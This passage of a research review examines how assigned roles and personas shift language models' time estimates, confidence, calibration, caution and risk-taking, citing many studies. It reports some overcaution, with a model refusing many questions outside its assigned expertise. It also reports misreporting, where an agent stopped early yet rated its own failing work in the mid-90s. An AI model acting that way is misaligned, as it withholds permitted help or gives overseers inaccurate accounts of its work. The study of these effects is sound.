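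Confidence fell during tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues but rose for the Sonnet models in the study by Barkan and colleagues. The difference may come from who made the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy to read the unfinished work and told it to consider whether there were signs of confusion. A model given that instruction will probably find some. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause remains uncertain.

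A model's average estimate doesn't show whether it can predict which tasks it will fail. To measure this, researchers calculate how often a randomly chosen success received a higher estimated chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%. Before the work began, the figure was 62% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three figures were slightly lower after the work, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real. Seeing a plausible solution may have made the models more confident even when the solution was wrong.

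Gemini 3 Pro would be a poor choice for testing whether a powerful role raises confidence. With no special role, its estimates before it started averaged 99%, so they had almost no room to rise. An experiment that used only this model might find no effect even if the role made most other models more confident.

Training can reduce these errors. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) took a small model whose stated confidence barely distinguished success from failure and rewarded it when its confidence matched the eventual result. In a simulated household, this cut the model's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, measured across groups of forecasts with similar confidence. The normal level of overconfidence may therefore change from one model release to the next, so a framing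 experiment needs a baseline for each model it tests.

### Why a forecast can be too long and too confident

In one study, GPT-5.5 forecast that rebuilding programs would take about four times as long as it did. It also scored its finished programs about 20 percentage points higher than the share of hidden tests they passed. Rating finished work is different from predicting success, but the error is optimistic in both cases.

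Stopping too early can make an agent's time estimate too long and its confidence too high. Suppose an agent forecasts that moving the company's database will take 60 minutes and is 90% sure that it will succeed. It copies the data in 20 minutes, sees no error messages and stops. But the copy has lost everyone's access permissions, so the move has failed. The forecast was three times too long and the confidence was misplaced. If the agent had noticed the problem and spent another 40 minutes fixing it, the move would have succeeded in 60 minutes, as predicted.

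Sol's results in the program-rebuilding study fit this pattern. It often stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of how complex the program was, and scored 82%. Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%. Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s when its real score was below 50%. Opus 5 may be the better programmer, but Sol did stop with work left to do.

But early stopping cannot explain every forecast that is too long. Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 six longer tasks with tools, such as building a web page and debugging a small project. GPT-5 completed all six, so it had not stopped early, but its forecasts were 6 to 26 times as long as the 41 to 75 seconds each task took.

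Failure can also make a task take longer. GPT-4o completed only two of the same six tasks. Four of its runs lasted about ten minutes, and it had forecast too little time for three of them. An agent that keeps working on a fault it can't fix will overrun its forecast, like a person with the planning fallacy, and still fail.

Opus 5 tended to overestimate time and usually underrated its own programs, typically by more than 10 points. If a role made models more optimistic about everything, both of Opus 5's estimates would become more accurate.

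## Does a role change a model's time estimates?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing a model's rank, power or expertise changes its time estimates. AgentTime comes closest, but it changed whose time the model had to estimate, not the model's own role. The results suggest that an executive role could lengthen a model's forecast if the model answers as a human executive would, even though power may shorten people's forecasts.

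### Effort estimates from agents with job titles

Software teams often estimate effort before starting work, so research on automating those estimates is a place to look for an effect of roles. *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (Bui, Dam and Hoda, 2025) describes agents that take part in planning poker, in which each member of a team estimates a piece of work, the team discusses any differences, and everyone estimates again until they agree. Each session in the user study had three human developers and two agents with different job titles, such as front-end or back-end developer.

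The study does not report whether the titles led to different estimates. Its results come from a survey of 12 participants about working with the agents. The estimates were in story points, units of relative effort whose meaning varies between teams. The agents also saw other people's estimates before revising their own, so only the first-round figures could show the effect of a title by itself.

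Accuracy is also hard to score. In a separate test, Bui and colleagues measured how close a model came to the story points already recorded for past work. *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research*, a post on the Shape of Code blog, criticises papers that compare models with human estimates instead of actual times. If the developers' estimates were too optimistic, a role that made the model's estimates more realistic would lower its score.

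### Whose time does the model estimate?

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran 4,100 fresh sessions in which Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol read a task and forecast how long it would take, without doing it. The standard question was "How long will it take you to complete this task?" Other versions replaced "you" with "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Two further changes replaced words with near-synonyms, which showed how much a forecast moves when the wording shouldn't matter.

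| Change in wording | Fable 5's forecast | Sol's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "you" to "a skilled human professional" | about 4 times as long | about 3 times as long |
| "complete" to "finish" | 1.11 times | 1.07 times |
| "a skilled human professional" to "a human expert" | 1.03 times | 0.97 times |

Both models forecast only slightly more time for another frontier AI agent than for themselves, so most of the large increase came from asking about a human.

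On short tasks, neither model expected to be faster than a person, but on the longest ones the expected advantage was roughly tenfold. The gap was largest for rewriting LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code. Fable 5 forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a human, which is about two years of full-time work. The main exception was operating a desktop computer, where both models rated human experts above AI agents.

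The models also explained their forecasts differently depending on whether the forecast was for a human or for themselves. They occasionally named the person who had first done the task when forecasting for a human, but for themselves they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. This resembles the difference between the outside view and the inside view, but a model's explanation may not show how it reached the number.

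None of these sessions gave the model a role. If a system prompt contains "You are a senior executive" and the user asks "How long will it take you?", the model could answer for a human executive or for itself. The experiment shows how much that choice could affect the time estimate, but it doesn't show which option a model would choose.

The change to "a human expert" came closest to testing the effect of expertise, and it made almost no difference. But a skilled professional and an expert are nearly the same thing. Comparing a junior employee with a senior one might show a larger difference.

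Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports a similar check with the same limitation. Claude estimated how long people would need for the work in 1,800 conversations, under several descriptions of the worker. Estimates for an "employee with appropriate skills" and for a "human worker" competent in the field had a correlation of 0.89 on a logarithmic scale. The two descriptions therefore ranked tasks similarly, but they could still have given different times, because halving every estimate under one description would not change the correlation.

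Changing the person in the scenario seems to matter less for one measure of optimism. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked models separately for the probability that something would succeed and the probability that it would fail. A model that answers 60% and 50% has a total of 110%, which counts as an optimistic bias of 10 points. Changing the person from a stranger to "you" or "your friend" moved this bias by less than 2 points in both models tested. However, the measure misses any change that raises one answer and lowers the other by the same amount. If the model's answers moved to 70% and 40%, it would be more confident of success, but the total would still be 110%.

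### Two opposite predictions

If power affects models' time estimates as it affects people's, an executive role should shorten them. In Weick and Guinote's formatting experiment, people who recalled having power gave time estimates that averaged 62.5% of those from people who recalled being powerless.

If an executive role instead makes a model think about how long people take, it should lengthen the estimates. The AgentTime results suggest an increase of three or four times, though probably less on a short task. The two effects could also occur together. The table applies them to a hypothetical task that takes an agent 10 minutes, whatever its role. Without a role, the agent forecasts 30 minutes.

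| Hypothetical effect of the executive role | Forecast | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 min | 3 |
| Shortens the forecast, as power did for the students | 19 min | 1.9 |
| Makes the model forecast for a human | 90–120 min | 9–12 |
| Both | 56–75 min | 5.6–7.5 |

A forecast of 19 minutes is more optimistic than one of 30 but also more accurate. The figure rests on the assumption that power, rather than powerlessness, caused the whole difference between the students. In the last row, the role shortens the estimate exactly as power did, but the forecast is still about twice as long as without a role. An experimenter who compared only "executive" with "no role" would conclude that power lengthens forecasts.

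Whether shortening a forecast makes it more accurate depends on the original error. Suppose the original forecast is *r* times the actual time, with *r* above 1, and a role multiplies that forecast by *m*. The new forecast is proportionally closer to the truth if *m* is between 1/*r*² and 1. With a ratio of 3, the lower limit is 1/9, at which a 30-minute forecast for a 10-minute task would become 3.3 minutes, three times too short instead of three times too long. With Fable 5.1's average ratio of 1.3, the limit is 0.59, so multiplying by 0.625 would only just reduce the average error. It would also worsen every forecast that was already too short.

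Forecasts made after work has started may often be too short. *BAGEN* (2026) had agents predict, partway through a task, how much more of a limited budget, such as tokens, they would need. In all 20 combinations of model and task environment, predictions were too low more often than too high. A role that reduced those predictions would generally make them less accurate. The opposite result in AgentTime may be due to when the question was asked or to the difference between clock time and other resources.

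Several comparisons could separate the effect of power from the effect of suggesting a human. An executive and a junior employee are both human, so a difference between the model's forecasts in those two roles is more likely to come from rank. A statement such as "You are an AI agent with full authority over this project" gives power without suggesting a human, so it should shorten forecasts only if power does. Comparing tasks of different lengths would also help. If the model is basing its forecasts on human durations, a human role should lengthen them most on long tasks and might shorten them on desktop tasks.

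### How well do models estimate human time?

A model that forecasts for a human executive could still be wrong about how long people take. Garikaparthi found that models estimated "human-scale minutes" for tasks they finished in seconds, which suggests that human durations influence their forecasts even without a human role. But a forecast within the usual human range of minutes or hours can still be wrong about how long a particular task takes people.

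In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how long tasks take humans. One set of tasks was 500 real software issues that people had sorted into four time categories, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The models' estimates varied too little to separate the longer categories well. The other set was security puzzles from hacking competitions, which the models ranked in roughly the right order, but they consistently overestimated the times.

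Part of the second error may come from a mismatch in the comparison. The prompt specified an experienced researcher working alone, but the recorded time was for the first human solution in the competition. The fastest competitor should beat a typical one, so even a perfect estimate for a typical researcher would look too long.

Liu and colleagues got better results without asking a model for a time. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, then converted difficulty into minutes using 170 other tasks with known human times. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. On the security puzzles, 92.3% of these estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. Shape of Code reports that 66% of human estimates for software tasks of a few hours were within a factor of two. The human estimators had a harder job, however, because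 the statistical method can estimate a task's time only after many models have attempted it.

The prompts in both tests began by giving the model an expert role, such as "You are an expert software engineering analyst". Neither test included a prompt without the role, so the results can't show whether it helped. The prompts also contained example durations, and the one for software issues told the model to lean towards higher estimates when uncertain. Any of these could have affected the answers.

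Anthropic found similar errors without an expert role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the time for 1,000 software tasks from their titles and descriptions, and it generally overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The developers knew the code, so the model did fairly well to come this close. The models and tasks were different from those in *BRIDGE*, but the expert role is probably not the main reason that estimates vary too little. These models are several releases old, and newer ones may do better.

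Models may estimate time better when they have more information about the work. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, GPT-5 read condensed records of finished coding sessions, including the code, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This is hard to compare with Sonnet's 0.46 on the same kind of scale, because METR compared GPT-5's estimates with people's estimates, while Anthropic used recorded times.

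GPT-5's estimates were mostly longer than the human ones. METR suggests this is partly because its staff usually do work they know well, so they are faster than a generic experienced engineer. By the same reasoning, an executive who rarely moves databases should need longer than a database engineer. A model that took the role literally might therefore forecast more time for the executive, even if it associated power with optimism.

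## Does an expert role make a model more confident or more cautious?

Expertise differs from power, since a specialist may have no say over a budget, but both give a person status. In studies of language models, expert roles seldom make answers more accurate. Models predict higher scores for experts, although that may not mean they become more confident in themselves. Detailed expert roles also tend to produce longer answers with more caveats, whereas power is thought to make people pay less attention to obstacles.

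### Expert roles and accuracy

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. In some prompts, the model was described as a world-class expert in a subject such as physics or law. In others, it was described as a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt.

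No expert role reliably raised scores on the science questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the other questions, Basil and colleagues found nine significant drops in score, and only one of the six models improved significantly in any expert role. That model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 8.9 percentage points higher as an engineering expert.

Roles that implied ignorance often lowered scores. On the science questions, o4-mini did worse in all three of these roles. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did 9.8 points better in the role of a young child. An experiment with dozens of comparisons will probably produce a few odd results like this by chance.

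The baseline used the standard system prompt, which already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment shows what an expert role adds to a flattering description. The role might have a slightly larger effect if added to an empty prompt.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks, mostly in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, and got slightly more favourable results. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. On average, fixed labels such as "expert in biology" didn't improve performance significantly, but narrower roles that another model wrote for each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, did. Those narrower roles also indicate the question's topic, so they may have worked as hints.

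Giving a model an irrelevant name or favourite colour significantly changed its accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. The typical effect is smaller, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues used the worst result among twelve names or six colours. Even so, the results show why an experiment on roles needs an irrelevant role as a control. If "Your name is Victor" changes an estimate as much as "You are an expert" does, expertise is probably not the cause.

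Earlier enthusiasm for expert roles came partly from ratings of answer quality. The 2023 paper that introduced the ExpertPrompting technique claimed drastic improvements based on such ratings. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) measured accuracy instead and found an average gain of 1%, which was not statistically significant (*p* = .21). Both results could be right if an expert role makes answers look better without making them correct more often.

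If an expert role raises a model's confidence without changing its accuracy, the model usually becomes more overconfident. Higher confidence would improve calibration only if the model had been underconfident, and most tested models are not.

A layperson role could therefore improve calibration. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly in any role, and the layperson role lowers its average confidence from 70% to 60%, its average confidence would then match its accuracy.

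### Expert roles and stated confidence

Extraverted people tend to be more overconfident, while people high in neuroticism often underestimate their own performance, according to research cited in *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026). An early experiment found no such difference between a language model told it was confident and one told it was cautious. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) began the prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT", then asked for an answer and a level of confidence. The calibration error was 0.274 with the confident prompt and 0.281 with the cautious one, and the two sets of confidence ratings looked similar.

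One reason may be that confidence had little room to rise. The models that Xiong and colleagues tested usually gave ratings between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. The words "confident" and "cautious" assign a trait rather than an expert role, so the result is weak evidence about expert roles. The experiment used a ChatGPT model from June 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Later work suggests that roles can matter. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which trains models to state calibrated confidence, avoids calling the model an expert in its system prompt because, it reports, that role had affected the model's stated confidence.

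Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested this with Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They showed each model ten science questions at a time, at levels from high school to expert. In one prompt, the model answered the questions as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, it estimated how many of the ten such a person would get right. They then compared the result with the model's estimate for itself:

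(confidence for the role − accuracy in the role) − (confidence for itself − accuracy as itself)

For example, if a model predicts 80% for an expert and 70% for itself, and scores 60% either way, the result is 20 − 10 = 10 points. All three models had clearly positive results for the expert and negative ones for the layperson. Their accuracy hardly changed between roles, so the differences came mostly from their predictions.

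Xu and colleagues conclude that expert roles can easily inflate a model's confidence, but their prompts allow another explanation. The researchers told the model "You are" an expert only when it answered the questions. To measure confidence, they described someone called A, an expert in the subject, and asked how many questions A could answer correctly. The model could reasonably have taken A to be a human expert and estimated that person's score instead of its own.

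On the graduate-level science questions that Basil and colleagues used, people with a PhD in the relevant field score 65%, compared with 34% for skilled non-experts who can search the web. Suppose a model predicts 70% for an expert and scores 41% when it answers in that role. That prediction is 29 points above the model's own score but only 5 points above the human experts' score. Time estimates have the same ambiguity, since they could also refer to either the model or a human expert.

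Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem, although it varied demographics instead of expertise. The prompt told the model that it was a person of a certain race, gender and age group and asked how many questions "you" could answer correctly. Llama 3 and Claude 3 became underconfident in these roles, while their accuracy barely changed. They were more underconfident when assigned an age of 18 to 24 or over 55 than when assigned an age in between. GPT-4o's confidence varied much less. At least in some older models, then, a description of a person can change the model's prediction of its own score with little effect on the score.

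The change from "you" to "A" could by itself also affect confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four possible answers to a question. The four ratings should add up to 100%, since only one answer is right. Average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the answers as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when it presented them as the user's. An experiment on expertise should therefore attribute the answers to the same party in every condition.

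The method of asking can have an even larger effect. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 short factual questions without assigning it a role. Its confidence averaged 87% when it answered each question and rated that answer, but only 25% when it predicted its score without answering. It answered about a third of the questions correctly in both cases. Changes this large could easily hide a difference of a few points between two roles.

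Minor rewording seems less of a problem. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence score on 100 questions. The scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, so the answers ranked similarly under both wordings, although one wording could still have produced higher scores overall.

### Expert roles and caveats

An expert role can make a model too cautious to answer. When Basil and colleagues made Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in 42% of attempts on average, typically explaining that it lacked the relevant expertise. The prompt called it a world-class expert, but the model also took the role to limit which questions it could answer. An executive role might similarly lead a model to leave a question about databases to an engineer.

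More often, the caution appears in the answer itself. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question without a role, with a plain label such as "You are an expert economist", and with a detailed role from a collection of 38. The detailed roles worked best when a search found several suitable ones and a second model chose among them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced each one.

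| Prompt | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| Plain expert label | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Detailed role | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

The detailed role increased depth by 0.54 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but made answers less clear and no more accurate. The answers were also substantially longer, and when Xiao and colleagues read them, they noticed more caveats, specialist terms and cautious language.

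This result is the opposite of what research on power would predict, but the experiment is a weak test of that prediction. An expert has knowledge but not necessarily control over anyone, and people often consult experts to find out what could go wrong.

The caution may also have come from the wording of the detailed prompts. Xiao and colleagues wrote them to encourage specialist framing and each profession's communication style, which for a doctor includes giving warnings. With the plain label, which gave no such encouragement, the model's safety score was slightly lower than with no role. If expertise alone made the model cautious, the plain label should have raised that score too.

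The observation about caveats also comes from reading the answers, not from measuring how much of the text was about problems. The safety score is better evidence because it covers every answer, but it rose by only 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

Whether the extra material helped depended on the question. Answers given in the detailed role scored slightly higher than answers without a role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38, averaged over all measures) and lower on requests for explanation (4.32 against 4.44). The detailed role's answers did best in medicine and psychology, while answers without a role did best in technology. The company asking how to move its database wants advice about technology, so these results give no clear reason to add an expert role.

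### More expertise, less reliability

In Ji and colleagues' experiment, roles made most models write with more expertise but follow instructions less well. This experiment comes closer to measuring attention to obstacles because its score for expert depth includes awareness of trade-offs and unusual cases, along with sensible priorities and correct use of specialist concepts. They applied the same checklist to the answers written with and without the role.

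The effect of the expert role varied greatly between models. It increased expert depth by about 0.8 standard deviations in four Qwen models, 0.53 in Gemini 3 Flash and 0.46 in GPT-5.4, but made almost no difference in Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A researcher who tested only one of these models could therefore conclude that roles matter a great deal or not at all.

Answer length explains part of the gain. For the Qwen models, the improvement fell from 0.97 to 0.46 points on the five-point scale when only pairs of about equally long answers were counted. The gain also depended on which model judged the answers. When Ji and colleagues had four models score the same 200 pairs, three models' scores showed an improvement of 0.28 to 0.37 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's showed 0.05.

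One example shows what a real gain in attention to obstacles might look like. A user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic method for predicting sepsis. With "as a data scientist" added to the request, it also warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. But Ji and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

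Roles can also lead a model to add details it can't support. Ji and colleagues looked in answers for statistics, citations, names and other specifics that had no basis in the prompt. They didn't check whether these details were false, so "unsupported" is more accurate than "fabricated".

The effect on this score was small, ranging from a loss of 0.16 standard deviations to a gain of 0.14, and GPT-5.4 became slightly more reliable. In the Qwen models, the loss disappeared after adjusting for length, which suggests that longer answers gave the models more chances to add unsupported details. The difference was clearer when a judge compared the two answers side by side and preferred the one written with a role in only 22% to 36% of comparisons, depending on the model.

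Unsupported statistics could be a particular problem for forecasts. They made up about a third of the 321 failures that Ji and colleagues examined in answers the largest Qwen model gave when assigned a role. A model in an expert role might appear to take the outside view by writing that similar database moves take four hours on average, when it has no data behind the figure. A test of planning should therefore check where such a figure comes from before treating it as a sign of careful judgement.

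The loss in following instructions was larger and more consistent, at 0.30 to 0.60 standard deviations across the eight models. Adjusting for length did not reduce it. The loss was greatest for instructions about an answer's content, such as word limits and forbidden words, and smaller for those about titles and section labels. If a prompt asks for exactly five risks and the model in the expert role lists eight, the extra three may reflect a missed instruction rather than greater caution.

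### Weighing obstacles or writing like an expert

More caveats might mean that the model has considered more obstacles, or only that it is imitating the way experts write. Xiao and colleagues favour the second explanation for much of their result, linking the gain in depth to "changes in discourse style rather than purely factual improvements". The sepsis example suggests that a role can sometimes change the substance as well.

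Asking the model to explain itself would not settle whether an expert role makes it more confident or more cautious. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell which answer a teenager had written. One model gave a detailed account of why it had gone wrong, yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six when it judged the answers blind. This is a small case study, but it shows that a model can describe its mistakes fluently and still judge poorly.

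Stated confidence has a similar weakness. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that it may reflect learned rhetoric instead of the model's uncertainty. If so, an expert role could change the stated confidence just as it changes the vocabulary. A better test would be to change the facts and see whether the answer changes with them.

In the database example, an experimenter could prepare two versions of the request, one in which the company's records show that the last backup failed and one in which they show that it worked. A model that weighs obstacles should warn about a failed backup mainly in the first version, while a model that only imitates an expert's style might do so in both. The table uses invented results to show how this test could distinguish the two models.

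| Hypothetical result | Warns when the backup failed | Warns when the backup worked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Expert role changes only the style | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Expert role improves attention to obstacles | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

If the experimenter used only the version with the failed backup, the two expert roles would look equally good.

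A model can also mention a problem without taking it into account. If the model in the expert role warns about the failed backup but gives a 90% chance of success in both versions, the warning has had no effect on the estimate. An estimate that falls to 60% when the backup has failed suggests that the model has probably used the information. Whether 60% is right would still depend on how often such moves succeed.

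Another test would keep the plan the same and change only the role of the model that judges it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) contains a suitable prompt, which shows a model one of its earlier answers and asks it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". An experimenter could collect plans written without a role, have the model rate each plan with and without an expert role, and then carry out the plans to check the ratings.

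A plan's chance of success would not depend on the model's role when rating it, so any change in the ratings would come from the role or from random variation. If the expert role lowered confidence mainly in the plans that failed, it would improve the model's judgement. If it lowered confidence equally in good and bad plans, as happened when Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to hunt for bugs, the model would be more cautious but no better at finding problems.

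## Does a senior or bold role make a model take more risk?

Models usually take more risk when prompted to seek it. The effect of giving them a profession or rank is harder to predict, and no published study seems to have compared senior and junior roles in the same job. The caveats in a model's answer don't show how much risk it will choose to take.

### Medical and executive roles

Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, tested five medical language models on triage. For each patient, the model recommended staying at home, routine care or emergency care. The cases came from 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 people with routine complaints. The researchers either left the system prompt unchanged or added one sentence giving the model the role of a helpful assistant, an emergency physician or an emergency nurse.

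Risk propensity here is the share of all patients whom the model sends to emergency care. Risk sensitivity is the number of patients the model treats as more urgent than they are, divided by the number it treats as less urgent than they are. A model that overestimates urgency for 8 patients and underestimates it for 10 has a risk sensitivity of 0.8. Despite the names, a higher score on either measure means more caution about patients' health, but also more unnecessary emergency visits.

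Medical roles, which are high-status, made the models more careful in the sense that they raised both scores compared with the non-medical prompts. The largest increase in risk propensity was 0.21, or 21 more emergency decisions per 100 patients. The largest increase in risk sensitivity was 0.76, in a different model.

The same roles improved accuracy on emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points but often reduced it on routine cases, by roughly 10 points. A general shift towards emergency care could explain both results. Suppose a role makes a model send 20 more patients from each group to emergency care, and 18 of the 20 in the emergency group need it but only 2 of the 20 in the routine group do. The model would correct 18 errors and make 2 new ones in the emergency group, but correct 2 and make 18 new ones in the routine group. The role would have made the model more likely to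 choose emergency care without making it better at judging individual patients.

Abdullahi and colleagues chose physician and nurse roles partly because they differ in authority, which is the closest the study comes to testing rank. Both roles improved accuracy on emergency cases. But physicians and nurses also differ in training and duties, so even a clear difference in results between the two roles would not have isolated the effect of seniority.

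An executive role implies rank more directly. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) told five models "You are the CEO" of an invented company and asked them to move money between its business units. Each of the 13 scenarios included the company's finances, its past decisions, limits on transfers, and conflicting advice from four other executives. The boldness score measured whether the amount moved suited the company's situation, so moving more money did not always raise the score.

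The most common failure was moving too little, which happened in 21 of the 65 plans. Every model scored lowest on boldness, between 58 and 70 out of 100. The scoring may explain part of this, because it gives a heavier penalty to a timid plan for a company that needs change than to an aggressive plan for a company that needs stability. Each model also attempted each scenario only once.

The benchmark has no comparison without the role, so it can't show whether being called a chief executive made the models bolder. They might have moved even less money without the title. The results do show that the models' choices varied widely under the same title. In a scenario where the company was running short of cash, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21% of the capital and Qwen-Plus moved 7%. In another, where the market for a unit the company had been funding shrank by 35%, Claude moved 3% and Qwen-Plus moved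 22%.

### Instructions to seek or avoid risk

An instruction in a prompt can make a role seem to affect risk-taking. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1 gamble as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The poor character's sessions lasted 34 times as long as the rich character's. But the prompt gave the rich character $10,000 and told it to avoid unnecessary risk, while it gave the poor character $50 and told it to take calculated risks. The difference could come from the label, the money or the instruction. The paper points out that the poor character's instruction did not ask for such long sessions, but the instruction did give the model a reason to keep playing.

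Other experiments change only the instruction. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sell an item in each of 60 auctions. Before each auction, the model set a reserve price (the lowest price it would accept) between 0 and 100. A higher reserve can bring in more money but makes a sale less likely.

The models set higher reserve prices when told to favour higher-risk prices for the chance of more profit. Telling them to favour lower-risk prices changed little, because they were already cautious. With neither instruction, their average reserve prices ranged from 16 to 23, compared with 27 for people. When there was only one buyer, GPT-4o's reserve price averaged about 2, so it could hardly go lower.

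A higher reserve was not necessarily a worse decision. In these auctions, the chance that a buyer would pay at least *r* was:

1 − (*r*/100)^(1/3)

With one buyer, a reserve of 2 sells the item about 73% of the time and earns 1.5 on average. A reserve of 42 sells it only about 25% of the time but earns 10.5, the highest possible average. An instruction to seek risk could therefore have improved GPT-4o's results in these rounds. The instruction changed the model's prices, but the auction doesn't show whether the model became more willing to take risks or better at pricing.

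Feng and colleagues also asked the models to order stock before they knew how much they could sell. Both instructions worked in this task. The models ordered more as risk-seeking managers and less as risk-averse ones. Their usual orders were close to the most profitable quantity, which left room to move in either direction. But the instructions explicitly told the risk-seeking manager to over-order and the risk-averse manager to under-order, so the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions.

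The instructions in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* don't mention the task, so its results are more informative. In each of 120 rounds, agents based on Llama 3.3 70B looked for food at one of nine locations. Location 1 gave 1 point, location 2 gave 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9. The higher-numbered locations were closer to a predator, and each attack took away 10 points. The agents had to learn from experience how likely an attack was at each location.

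The researchers summarised each agent's attitude to risk with a number, θ, which they estimated from its choices. In their model, an agent values a location as follows:

chance of no attack × reward^θ − chance of attack × 10^θ

When θ is 1, this is the average number of points the location gives, so the agent is neutral about risk. A lower θ makes large rewards less attractive relative to small ones. At 0.5, for example, a reward of 81 points counts 4.5 times as much as a reward of 4 points, instead of about 20 times. When θ is above 1, the agent seeks risk.

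The study tried eight instructions, with 50 agents for each.

| Instruction, in brief | Average θ |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise, so take the safe option | 0.00 |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise, so lean towards safety | 0.00 |
| Seek the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly | 0.33 |
| Take the bolder option only if it pays off on balance | 0.57 |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
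| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile, so lean towards boldness | 1.40 |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile, so lean towards boldness | 1.43 |
| Risks are worth taking for larger rewards, so choose the bold option | 1.46 |

Agents with no instruction averaged 0.65, and people averaged 0.74. Five of the texts formed a scale from most cautious to boldest, and an agent's θ had a rank correlation of 0.94 with its text's place on that scale. But the steps between texts were very uneven. Every agent given either of the two most cautious texts stayed at location 1 in every round, even though one of those texts only told it to lean towards safety. The three boldest texts had almost the same effect.

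The third text in the table told agents to seek the highest average payoff, as an agent with a θ of 1 does, but it made them more cautious than no instruction at all. The researchers then used it as their risk-averse profile. In the main experiment, agents with this text averaged 7.7 points a round in the second half of their time alone, while agents told to lean towards boldness averaged 14.7. Predators attacked the bolder agents in 58% of rounds and the cautious ones in 15%, but the bolder agents' larger rewards more than made up for the attacks.

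Plain descriptions that gave no plan of action, such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", moved θ from 0 to 1.35 across five levels, about as far as the more detailed texts did. Descriptions based on broad personality traits moved it only from 0.07 to 0.92 and also changed how the agents learned from attacks. These comparisons used only 10 agents per text, but they suggest that an instruction has to mention risk to control it well.

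A newer model, GPT-5-nano, also responded strongly to this kind of instruction. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), models ran companies in a race to develop AI. In each round, a company could develop safely or choose a faster, unsafe option that brought a larger immediate reward but could make the winner lose everything. The researchers described the company's executive at six levels of risk tolerance. When GPT-5-nano was leading the race, it chose the unsafe option 6% of the time with the two least risk-tolerant descriptions and 63% of the time with the two most risk-tolerant ones. All six descriptions were of executives, so the increase came from the stated attitude to risk, not the job.

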